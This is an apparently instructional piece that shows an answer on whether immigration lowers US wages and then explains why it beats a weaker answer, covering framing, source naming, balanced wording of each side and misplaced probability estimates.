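> Over ten years or more, immigration has had little effect on the average pay of US-born workers, but it may have lowered pay for those who didn't finish high school, according to a 2016 review by the National Academies of Sciences. Economists still disagree about how much. After about 125,000 Cubans came to Florida in 1980, David Card found almost no effect on wages in Miami, while George Borjas found a large fall among men without a high-school diploma. Their results differ partly because they counted different workers. Whether to cut immigration also depends on what you value. If you give priority to the lowest-paid workers already here, possible wage losses are a reason to admit fewer people who would compete with them, or to help those workers in some other way. What immigrants gain by coming, if you count that too, is a reason to admit more. People also weigh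 family ties, duties to refugees, border enforcement and the pace of cultural change. You can't work out how to weigh these from the wage studies, and I won't pick a side on that.

The better answer opens with the finding, because many readers will read only the first sentence, while the poor one opens with a sentence that would fit almost any political question. The better answer also puts the possible losses in the same sentence as the small average effect, so that neither side can easily quote one without the other. It specifies the country, the period and the workers, which the question left out. "Wages" could mean the pay of US-born workers, of earlier immigrants or of everyone, and the answers differ.

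The phrases "some studies find" and "others find" make the evidence sound evenly divided and give the reader no way to check. The better answer relies first on a review of many studies, then uses Miami to show what economists still argue about, and it names Card and Borjas so that a reader can look them up. The evidence is mixed, and much depends on who counts as a low-skilled worker, which is itself disputed.

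The poor answer also describes the two sides unevenly. Supporters "point to" benefits, as if everyone could see them, while critics "worry", and the worry about crime is irrelevant to the question. For each position, the better answer gives something a person could value and then what that value is a reason to do. It includes other ways of helping low-paid workers because the "and" in the question suggests that falling wages would settle the matter. Someone could believe that wages fall and prefer to offset the losses with tax credits, or believe that they don't fall and still want fewer immigrants for other reasons.

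The phrase "60% confident" was removed because it applied a probability to a choice between aims. An assistant could reasonably put a probability on a narrower claim, such as that the next large study will find a fall in pay for workers without a diploma.

The better answer still isn't neutral in its effects. Its first clause will please supporters of immigration, and a restrictionist may think the answer should have opened with the workers who lost out. The review dates from 2016 and doesn't cover the immigration of the past decade, so an assistant with web access should look for newer work before relying on it. The answer is also too long for many threads, where its first and last sentences would be enough.

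A user who doubts that an answer about immigration is fair can ask the opposite question, "Did immigration help the economy, and should it be increased?" The new answer should add evidence about growth but still mention the possible losses for workers without a diploma and leave the choice of aims to the reader.
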